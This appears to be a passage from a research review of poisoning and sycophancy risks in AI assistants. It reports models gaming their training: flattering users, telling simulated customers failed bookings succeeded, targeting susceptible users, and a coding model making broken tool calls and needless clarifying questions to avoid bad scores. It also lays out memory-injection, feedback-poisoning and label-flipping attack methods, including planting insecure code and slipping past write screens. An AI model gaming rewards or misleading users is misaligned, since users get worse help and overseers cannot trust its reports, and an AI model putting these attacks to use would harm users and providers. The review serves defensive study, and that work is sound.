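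The agents stored the planted content in about 98% of attempts. Most of these memory systems keep every message in some form, so the attacker had to do little to get content stored. The two that rewrite messages before storing them, Mem0 and ExpeL, sometimes lost the harmful part. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, the agents later retrieved the poisoned entry an average of about 94% of the time, but with the other two models some rates were as low as 57% and 65%.

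The reported 60% activation rate is how often, on average, the agent followed the entry after retrieving it. Multiplying this by the write rate gives an overall success rate of at most about 59% of attempts, and lower where retrieval often failed.

MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, contains 3,240 attacks of six kinds. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. Their "attack success rate" measures only whether an attack writes an entry. A second rate covers retrieval and use together, and is calculated only over the attacks that wrote an entry. The last column below shows the product of the two rates for each kind of attack, averaged across kinds with equal weight.

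| Agent | Written (%) | Affected a later answer, if written (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.3 | 17.4 | about 5 |
| HERMES | 66.7 | 64.7 | about 43 |

The two agents use the same language model, so the eightfold difference must come from how they handle memory. HERMES saves information more freely and puts its memories into every new session, while OpenClaw looks at its memory only when it decides to search. OpenClaw's more cautious design presumably also misses more of what the user wanted it to remember, but MPBench doesn't measure this.

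### How realistic the attacks are

Researchers chose the conditions of all these experiments, and different conditions can give very different results. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest example, an attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks questions that lead the agent to reason wrongly, for instance by treating one patient's records as another's. The agent saves its reasoning as an example for similar questions, and copies it when a victim later asks one. In this design, the agent uses user feedback to decide which records to save, so the attacker can approve the poisoned ones.

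The MINJA attack wrote its records into memory in 98.2% of attempts and produced the intended wrong reasoning in 76.8%. It depends on all users sharing one memory, so a personal profile that only its owner's conversations can change isn't vulnerable unless the attacker takes over the account.

The test conditions were also favourable. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports what happened when the memory already held six correct records for the victim. How often the attack succeeded then depended on how many records the agent retrieved for each question:

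| Model | 3 records | 5 records | 10 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 20% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 13% | 27% |

The paper's prediction that attacks would be much harder still in a hospital system with millions of records may be too optimistic for a personal profile. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) loaded 1,000 harmless entries into the memory and then repeated the sleeper and GhostWriter attacks with different memory software. In ten combinations of memory software and agent, an entry derived from the planted text was still among the top five results 68–86% of the time. An attacker who knows what the victim is likely to ask about can write an entry that matches those questions, however many other entries there are.

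Writing was the bigger obstacle. The harmful content survived this step in only 34–54% of attempts, compared with about 98% for GhostWriter in the original study. About a third of all attempts succeeded from start to finish. These lower rates are not an upper limit, because Zang and colleagues used them as a baseline for their own stronger attack.

There is little sign so far that criminals use the technique on a large scale. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) quotes one practitioner, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia, who thought in November 2026 that attackers didn't yet use memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations had come from researchers. This is compatible with Microsoft's findings if by "attackers" he meant criminals and not marketing departments.

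One person's impression is weak evidence, though, and a poisoned entry is hard to notice. Researchers also keep finding vulnerabilities in real products. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco describes a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, a programming agent. The vulnerability has since been fixed. It seems reasonable to expect promotional attempts now and to prepare for more harmful ones.

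### What the defences block and cost

The main options differ in the stage they protect and in who bears the cost:

| Defence | What it blocks best | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance labels | Claims in web pages, emails and files | Text that users paste, and links that fill in a prompt | Some of the user's real wishes, when they refer to outside text |
| Confirmation by the user | Claims the user recognises as false | Claims approved without reading | Interruptions |
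| Screening of writes | Entries that look risky or come from strangers | Plausible facts, and attacks adapted to the screen | Extra model calls and some lost memories |
| A list the user can edit | Later use of an entry the user has spotted | Anything the entry has already caused | The user's time |

#### Provenance labels

One way to label outside text is to wrap it in markers in the model's input and tell the model never to form memories from anything between them. Pulipaka and colleagues found that this worked very well for some models and badly for others. For false preferences and beliefs, it cut GPT-5.5's write rate from 99.8% to 4.6%, and Claude's and Gemini's to zero, but DeepSeek still wrote 78.8% of them. MPBench also gives reason to doubt this method, since many of its test cases labelled the planted text as untrusted and told the agent to treat it that way.

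They also tried instructions without markers, using software to find the most protective wording. On Kimi-K2.6, this cut the write rate from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an adaptive attacker who could see the new instructions raised it to 64.6%. With these instructions, the models still saved memories when a user directly asked them to, but that is the easiest case. A builder would also want to know whether the assistant still learned from hints.

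A firmer approach is a provenance filter run by ordinary software, whose rule can't be overridden by persuasive text. The comparison with CAPTURE showed that such a filter stops most instructions hidden in outside content but misses much of the text that users paste. The "Summarize with AI" links would also get through, unless the software records that a link filled in the prompt.

The label also has to carry over into summaries. Habler warns of "trust laundering", in which a system mixes untrusted data with trusted data until nobody can tell them apart. The safe rule is to treat a summary as untrusted if any part of its input was, but that soon marks most of a heavily used assistant's notes as untrusted. It would also reject some real preferences. If the programmer opens a colleague's report and says "lay out mine like this from now on", the rule would reject her request because the details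 of the layout come from the file.

#### Confirmation by the user

In that case the assistant could ask her. The security company Forcepoint has proposed a version of this, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. Each memory would carry its source, a note of whether the user had confirmed it, and a risk score. Wording meant to shape future behaviour would raise the score, as would an unfamiliar company or web address. If a new entry contradicted an old one, the system would hold the new one until the user decided. Entries about payments, banking or security contacts would count as riskier whatever their source.

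Asking the user in the chat to approve a new memory isn't safe enough. One kind of attack in MPBench plants a condition that an ordinary "yes" from the user fulfils, so the user appears to approve a memory they have never seen. This attack wrote an entry to memory in 67.9% of attempts on OpenClaw, more than any other kind. The assistant's software should therefore show the exact entry and its source in a separate box, and accept approval only through a click in that box.

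The studies of sleeper poisoning, GhostWriter and MPBench didn't test asking users to confirm profile entries, so the benefit is uncertain. People who see many confirmation boxes will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to ask only about claims that come from outside text and any entry that could change where money or messages go.

#### Screening writes

Screening leaves the decision to software. The obvious candidates are existing filters for prompt injection, the older attack in which hidden text takes over the current conversation. Dash and colleagues tested four of these filters. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. If ten documents in 10,000 were poisoned, it would catch about seven and raise about 100 false alarms.

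PromptArmor detected 84% of the attacks with recognisable commands or triggers but only 43% of those phrased as ordinary information. The gap was larger when Torres and colleagues ran PromptArmor with a ChatGPT model, which detected 85% of GhostWriter messages written as orders and 6% of those written as polite descriptions.

They therefore built AM-Sentry, which judges whether an entry would be safe to keep. Its middle setting has a language model score each candidate from 0 to 1 on four questions. How useful is it ($u$)? How reliable ($q$)? How well does the system know its origin ($o$)? How much could this type of entry steer the agent ($t$)? AM-Sentry then saves the entry only if

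$$0.6u + 0.4q > 0.4 \quad\text{and}\quad t(1-o) < 0.6$$

The scoring guide gives an untrusted email an origin score of 0.2. An instruction has a type score of 1, so an instruction from a stranger gets a risk of 0.8 and AM-Sentry rejects it. But a preference has a type score of 0.5, which gives a risk of 0.4, and contact details have a type score of 0.1, which gives a risk of 0.08. At this setting, AM-Sentry will save a stranger's false claim about the user's preferences or a colleague's address if the judge considers it useful enough. As a result, with GPT-5.4-mini, at least 71% of the planted entries still got through in every memory system.

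The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist and rejects anything that could harmfully change the agent's behaviour. A second model then looks for signs that the planted text misled the first. This let through 15% of planted entries on average with three of the models, but 77% with the small Llama model, which struggled with the checklist.

AM-Sentry can also screen entries again when the agent retrieves them, to catch any that the first screen missed before the model acts on them. With the strictest setting and this second screen, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded from start to finish on those three models, and about 20% on Llama.

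In the memory system that Torres and colleagues report on most fully, the strictest setting or the retrieval screen usually lowered a score for matching the correct answers by only 0.01 to 0.04. The questions were about an invented working week, though, and the extra model calls take time and money. The attackers also didn't know about AM-Sentry. An adaptive attacker more than doubled the success rate against CAPTURE, so the 12% could well rise in the same way.

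#### Entries the user can see and delete

No filter catches everything, so users need to be able to check what the system has stored. Microsoft advises people to review their assistant's memories, delete any they don't recognise, and consider clearing the memory after clicking a questionable link. Its Copilot lets users delete individual memories or turn memory off.

This takes the builder little work, but it depends on users looking, and Microsoft points out that people may not suspect anything or know where to check. If the programmer reads "prefers short answers without code" in a bare list, she can't tell whether the assistant worked this out from her own complaints or took it from a web page. If each entry had its source and date beside it, she could recognise a false one at once. Habler also recommends expiry dates, which would limit how long an overlooked entry can do harm.

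The list has to include everything that can influence an answer, including preferences, condensed notes and saved procedures. Otherwise the user may delete a false address from her profile while a copy remains in the agent's instructions for sending the weekly report. Deleting every copy stops future reports from going to the stranger, but it can't recall those already sent.

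## Deciding how much weight user approval gets in training

Sincere feedback can mislead a system too. Suppose the programmer asks whether her database design is ready to launch. One answer explains that it will lose orders when two customers buy at once. Another praises the design and mentions the problem only in passing. She may prefer the second answer, give it a thumbs-up, and lose orders a month later.

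Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. A model trained to get users' approval can become sycophantic even if every rating is honest.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on 28 April began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

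OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

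OpenAI was more cautious about blaming memory. It had seen cases where a user's memories made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory broadly increases it. Its account gives no weights or measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from ratings.

The review before release failed too. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a live comparison of two versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy and no release test measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. An A/B test that relies on ratings and usage is unlikely to catch this kind of mistake, since the same answers score well on both the test and the new reward. OpenAI promised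 to let behavioural problems block future releases even when A/B results look good.

### How approval outweighs quality

Suppose a developer scores the two answers about the database as follows:

| Answer | Quality | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.9 |

If approval has a share $a$ of the total weight and quality has the rest, the honest answer scores $1-0.6a$ and the flattering one scores $0.7+0.2a$. The flattering answer scores higher once approval has more than 37.5% of the weight.

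Signals that are harmless individually can together make a flattering answer beat an honest one. Suppose quality has a weight of 1 and the developer tries two new signals that score answers the way approval does, each with a weight of 0.35. Either signal alone has 26% of the total weight, so the honest answer still wins. Together they have 41%, and the flattering answer wins.

The threshold also varies between users and questions. If the honest answer is better by $\Delta_q$ on quality and the flattering one by $\Delta_a$ on approval, the flattering answer wins when

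$$a > \frac{\Delta_q}{\Delta_q+\Delta_a}$$

For a user who takes criticism badly and rates the honest answer only 0.1 for approval, the threshold falls to 27%. For the original user, it falls to 9% if the quality score reflects little of the flaw and the flattering answer scores 0.95. Because the threshold varies this much, no single cap on the weight of approval is safe for everyone.

The threshold determines the direction in which training pushes the model, and the strength of training determines how far the model moves. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores 0.8 and the honest one 0.7. The formula behind DPO weights each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is its score and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. Under this formula, a model that starts by flattering the programmer 20% of the time would end up doing so 40% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and 65% at $\beta=0.05$.

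In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result. For a question that contains a false belief, training makes agreement more common exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of $\exp(r/\beta)$ than the correcting ones. If training is weak, comparing their average rewards is enough. If training is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make agreement more common even when the correcting answers have a higher average reward.

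For example, suppose honest answers always score 0.8, while flattering ones score 0.7 nine times out of ten and 1.0 otherwise. The flattering answers average 0.73, and training at $\beta=0.2$ makes them less common. But training at $\beta=0.05$ raises the odds of flattery by a factor of 5.6, which a builder who checked only the average scores would miss.

### Models that single out susceptible users

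In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a model on user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users and rate the conversations. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, trained the model on them with KTO, and repeated the process with new conversations.

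They used four settings:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to encourage it.
- When a booking tool failed, users couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- Some users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
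- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar ones.

In the first version of the experiment, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. It did so even when it wasn't told that the users were gullible. These users have a lower threshold in the reward mix, and a model that can recognise them gets the most reward by treating them differently.

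The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no differently from the original on those tests, even without the added data.

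The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them. In the therapy and political settings, the model became harmful even though the veto had left only borderline conversations in the training data. These results suggest that removing the worst examples isn't enough if the remaining ratings still favour slightly worse answers.

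Williams and colleagues chose these settings because they expected problems, and they call the feedback in the third setting unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to find and exploit susceptible users if they exist, but it can't show how many real users would reward such answers.

### Whether real users reward harmful answers

There is some evidence that a minority of users approve of responses that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for their potential to distort users' beliefs or lead users to act against their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received an above-average share of thumbs-up.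 Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it.

This supports Williams and colleagues' assumption about susceptible users, but not their finding that training exploits them. The researchers also caution that the ratings may reflect a genuine wish to defer to the assistant.

In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) dispute the broader claim that people simply prefer agreement. They point out that agreement is often appropriate, for instance when the user is right. In three public collections of preference labels, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

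There were exceptions. For false claims about morals and relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the answer they prefer, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values. So the bias depends on who gives the feedback and how a developer asks for it. Chatbot Arena seems closer to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a live product.

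A small average bias can still lead to serious harm. Strong training can amplify the bias, and a personalised model may be able to find the few users for whom it is large.

### Profiles and agreement

A profile can make a model more sycophantic without any further training. *PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes three ways this happens: the model repeats a belief stored in the profile, flatters the user's self-image, or defers to the user's claimed expertise. If the programmer's profile lists her as a database expert, the assistant may be less willing to criticise her design. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds a fourth, in which the assistant confirms a memory it doesn't have.

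Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with two weeks of real conversations from 38 students. They asked five models about ten personal conflicts based on Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person asking had done anything wrong. The table gives the rate without any context and the estimated change, in percentage points, when the model also received a student's conversations or a profile made from them:

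| Model | No context | With conversations | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For the first three models, a profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was based on. The profile came with a prompt about personalising the answer, which may explain part of the difference.

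Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users and 14 models. Placing a user's profile directly before a question designed to invite sycophancy raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Using someone else's profile made little difference, so the effect depends on the profile matching the user. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

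OpenAI said in May 2025 that it lacked evidence of this kind, and these experiments provide it, at least for several models. They don't show how often real profiles cause harm, because both used questions chosen to elicit agreement from the model.

### Training on live user behaviour

Meta has tested training on approval with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which answers from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with different weights on this reward, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from the public:

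| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, so training on hearts taught the model to say goodbye. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes did so after every message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and both had lower safety scores. Han and colleagues report a more cheerful tone but nothing like the manipulation in the simulations. They based this partly on reading examples, and they say their methods could miss subtler changes.

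The 28% increase meant only 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers, and it came with a 16% lower helpfulness score. Hearts did seem to have some connection with lasting satisfaction. New users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later, although this is only a correlation.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming model Composer on how users respond to the model's work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

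Composer also learned to exploit its reward in two ways. Cursor initially discarded examples with broken tool calls, so Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer later began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. A builder who wants an assistant to ask questions when it is unsure should therefore penalise unnecessary ones.

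Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each time the model tries to cheat, it shows Cursor what to fix. Their argument is more convincing for code than for personal advice. A programmer will probably notice if her program stops working, but the simulated customers couldn't see that their booking had failed.

### Comparing the remedies

A developer can limit the weight on approval, measure satisfaction later, or refuse to let approval compensate for poor quality. We can compare these options using the database example, starting with a 50% weight on approval. Suppose that a month later, the programmer would rate the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. The last column shows what happens if the quality score misses most of the flaw, so that the flattering answer gets 0.95.

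| Remedy | Honest | Flattering | Flattering, if the quality score misses the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Cap approval at 25% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Take half of the approval score from the later rating | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Require a quality of at least 0.9 | 0.70 | Ruled out | 0.93 |

All three remedies work if the quality score is accurate but fail if it misses the flaw. Even then, taking the whole approval score from the later rating would put the honest answer ahead, by 0.90 to 0.73, because the later rating reflects the lost orders and the quality score does not.

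Capping the weight given to user approval is the easiest remedy to apply. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights effectively limited the damage, but their model still learned to say "bye" more often at the lowest weight. One reason may be that each reward scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward didn't directly penalise a needless goodbye. Builders should score each answer on both quality and approval.

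Delayed measures are harder to collect. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. But a user may never discover that an answer was wrong, and satisfaction after a month is difficult to trace to one answer. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as whether users return can be much harder to model. Users may also return because they depend on the assistant rather than because it serves them well. The best delayed measures are specific to the task, such as whether code the assistant wrote is still in use.

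The third remedy is a limit that no user's preference can change. Han and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, rewarding hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower limit, a penalty on agreement just large enough to keep the trained model from becoming more sycophantic than the starting one. With equal weights in the database example, subtracting 0.1 from the flattering answer's score would keep flattery at 20%. The penalty wouldn't remove the sycophancy that was already there.

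Any such limit needs a reliable check, and using a language model as the judge doesn't guarantee one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness, chosen because judges applying them tended to favour sycophantic answers. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. A small Llama model trained on such instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The effect was modest but occurred for all 20 values. Where possible, the check should use facts that the model's wording can't affect, such as the booking system's record of whether a booking went through.

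The same limits should apply to profiles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task may call for correcting the user. That would also remove harmless preferences about length and tone, so a builder could instead withhold only the entries about the user's beliefs, self-image and expertise. The programmer could still get brief, gently worded criticism, but the answer would have to tell her that the design loses orders.

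## How a few hostile raters can change a model that everyone uses

In feedback poisoning, a hostile user rates answers to train a provider's shared model to repeat a false claim or behave badly. A programmer might then ask for a short script and get one with a security check switched off, because the hostile user had given high ratings to scripts written that way.

The number of hostile ratings needed to change a model depends on what the attacker controls and is trying to achieve, which explains most of the apparent disagreement among researchers. One experiment changed a model's choices with 100 poisoned items among 10,000 ordinary ones, while other researchers cite a proof that an attacker may need a very large number.

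### What the attacker controls

An attacker who controls only ratings has to work with prompts and answers that somebody else produced. A paid annotator is in this position, and so is an intruder who can change the labels in a stored dataset but not the text. Such an attacker can make a model prefer longer answers if the paired answers differ in length, but can't teach it that a company has gone bankrupt if none of the answers mention the company.

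An ordinary chatbot user controls the prompts as well as the ratings, so they can raise any subject. But the model writes the answers, so the attack works only if the user can get it to state the falsehood at least sometimes.

The most powerful attacker writes whole training examples, including the prompt, the answers and the label. Someone who publishes a preference dataset for others to download can do this.

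Results for one kind of attacker don't carry over to another. An attacker who adds whole training examples can include text that the model would never write, so the success rate of these attacks may overstate what a user who only rates outputs could achieve. But a user can concentrate on a subject that hardly any honest person rates, which an annotator with randomly assigned pairs can't do. Attackers also differ in what they know, since some studies of flipped labels let the attacker search the whole dataset for the most damaging labels to flip.

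The percentages also count different things, since "5% poisoned" can mean that the attacker reversed 5% of the existing labels or added 5% more examples. When DPO training begins, every label has a multiplier of 0.5. An added false label contributes 0.5 in the wrong direction. A flipped label does the same and also removes the 0.5 that the honest label contributed, so at that point one flip does as much damage as two additions.

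An attacker who chooses the prompts can skew the results even if every rating is honest. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes how to promote a model on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, by voting only in the language where that model does best. The experiments added as many as 10,000 votes, about 10% of the dataset, by copying real comparisons in that language. This attack distorts a ranking, not a model's weights, but the same selection could presumably bias a reward model trained on the votes.

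### Rewarding the model's own false answers

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel et al., revised 2026) studies attacks by an ordinary user. One attack targets a claim about an invented animal, the "wag". The attacker writes prompts that make the model about equally likely to describe wags as real or to deny that they exist, then gives a thumbs-up to the false answer and a thumbs-down to the true one. The provider later trains on these ratings along with everyone else's.

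A simple calculation shows why the attacker wants both answers to be likely. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability $p$. A thumbs-up on the false answer raises its log-odds in proportion to $1-p$, and a thumbs-down on the true answer raises them in proportion to $p$. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

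The push is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when $p$ is 0.01, so an attacker who asked about wags and waited for the model to invent them would make progress about 25 times more slowly. The push also approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1, because the model has nothing left to learn from the rating.

The attack can affect other users because the same weights produce the model's answers to both the attacker's strange prompts and ordinary ones. Making a statement about wags more likely in one setting can therefore make it more likely in others. In the experiments, the attack worked better when the attacker's prompt also contained the question that an ordinary user would ask.

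Hillel and colleagues tested whether models would go along with such prompts. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. The researchers did not train GPT-5 on the ratings, so its figure shows only that a prompt can steer a stronger model into producing the falsehood. Their main training experiments used Zephyr, a small open model, with simulated logs of prompts, answers and ratings. The ordinary feedback came from the public dataset UltraFeedback.

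### What the model learned

Most of the tests offered the model a true statement and a false one, so random guessing would give 50%. Other tests asked an open-ended question and had GPT-4o judge whether the answer contained the planted content. The table gives the main results:

| What the attacker planted | Training method | Poisoned items | Ordinary items | False option chosen | Planted content in open-ended answers |
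|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | KTO | 200 | 1,800 | 51–65% (5% before) | No effect |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 200 | 1,800 | 81% (34% before) | No effect |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 100 | 10,000 | 73% (34% before) | – |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 | 1,800 | 53% | 60% |
| False facts | KTO | 5,000 | 5,000 | – | 16% |
| Invented animal | DPO | 200 | 1,800 | 11% | 5% |

The fake news included a claim that the S&P 500, an index of American shares, had fallen 9% in a day. Before the attack, the model chose such claims 34% of the time, because small models often guess about financial events. The rate rose by 39 percentage points when poisoned items made up only 1% of the data.

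The attack was much less effective when the model had to write its own answer about a fact. When Hillel and colleagues used datasets of up to 5,000 items, with up to 40% poisoned, the model reverted to its earlier answers. It produced the false facts in 16% of answers only in a preliminary experiment where half of 10,000 items were poisoned. An attacker would have to supply half of a provider's feedback to match that experiment, which goes beyond the case of a few hostile raters.

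Insecure code was the exception, with the planted flaw appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after 200 poisoned items. The flaw was a setting that stops a program from checking a website's security certificate, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier because the model could already write the code both ways, so the poisoning only had to shift it towards the insecure version. For the programmer, this is the most worrying result, since the script would still run.

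The researchers also tested an attacker who could write false statements directly into the training data. With the same 200 poisoned items among 2,000, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of two-option tests and produced it in 93% of open-ended answers. At least for false facts, this access made a large difference, since the ordinary user's 200 ratings had no effect on open-ended answers.

A model can learn to prefer a planted answer yet rarely write it. Suppose training raises the probability of the planted answer from one in a million to one in 10,000, and lowers that of the true answer to one in 100,000. The model now ranks the planted answer higher but will almost never give either. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap with DPO, where the models' learned preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote. The attacker wrote whole pairs,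 making up 10% of the data, to make the model negative about AI whenever the subject came up. The planted attitude appeared in 30% of answers from a Pythia model and 7% from a Qwen model.

Different training settings may also explain part of the gap in *LLM Hypnosis*. The paper used one training pass over the data for the two-option tests. For the open-ended tests, it used three passes at a fifth of the learning rate to stop the model's output from collapsing.

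KTO had a far larger effect than DPO in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, although they call the effects comparable. With the same data, KTO raised the rate of choosing the false option from 5% to at least 51%. The figure for DPO was 11%, and the wording leaves it unclear whether this is the new rate or the increase, but either is far smaller than the effect of KTO. It's fair to conclude that DPO is not immune, but the experiment gives no reason to think it is equally vulnerable. KTO is probably more relevant to products with thumbs buttons because it can use single ratings.

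Zephyr's score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed in these experiments, so a provider who checked only general ability would have missed the attack. But Zephyr and the Qwen model used as a check each have only 7 billion parameters, and the researchers could not evaluate the safeguards that commercial providers may have.

### Why honest ratings may not cancel hostile ones

The 100 hostile ratings changed the model even though there were 10,000 honest ones. Hillel and colleagues hypothesise that this happened because the hostile ratings all push the weights in the same direction, while most honest ratings concern other subjects and push in unrelated directions.

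Suppose 100 hostile ratings each push the model one unit towards the false claim, for a total of 100 units. If 10,000 honest ratings each push it 0.01 units towards or away from the claim at random, they will typically add up to only about one unit. A hundred honest ratings on the same question could cancel the attack, but few people ask about wags.

The experiment didn't include a crowd of honest users rating answers to the attacked question, because its ordinary feedback came from a general dataset. It therefore shows that unrelated feedback gives little protection, but not how well relevant feedback would work. A false claim about a famous person would probably draw more opposing feedback than one about an obscure company.

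The training procedure also matters. Hillel and colleagues made one pass over the data, so the model learned from each poisoned item once, however many ordinary items there were. A provider could instead train on a fixed number of items drawn at random from everything it had collected. If it drew 2,000 items from a pool of 10,100 that included 100 poisoned ones, it would draw only about 20 of the poisoned items. The finding that the number of poisoned items matters more than their share may therefore not hold for every training procedure, although Hillel and colleagues cite 2025 work by Souly and colleagues that reported a similar finding.

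Attackers also benefit because users rate few answers. At the 0.6% rate found among Google's developers, collecting 10,000 honest ratings would take about 1.7 million answers, while one determined person could give 100 ratings in a few hours.

### Flipping labels in a stored dataset

An attacker who can change only labels has to find existing pairs that suit their purpose. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, wanted to make a Llama model with 7 billion parameters give longer answers, which cost more to produce, without obviously damaging its safety training. Their method, RankPoison, selects labels from a dataset of about 330,000 pairs as follows:

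1. Find the pairs where annotators preferred the shorter answer.
2. Keep those where a reward model trained on honest labels gives the two answers similar scores, so that flipping the label does little other damage.
3. Flip the labels of the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

For comparison, they also flipped the same number of labels at random from the pairs found in the first step:

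| Labels | Average answer length in tokens (pieces of text) | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| Random flips | 74 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 86 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

RankPoison affected answer length more than random flips did and harmed safety less, which would make it harder to notice. In a second experiment, it made the model favour longer answers mainly when the question began with "How".

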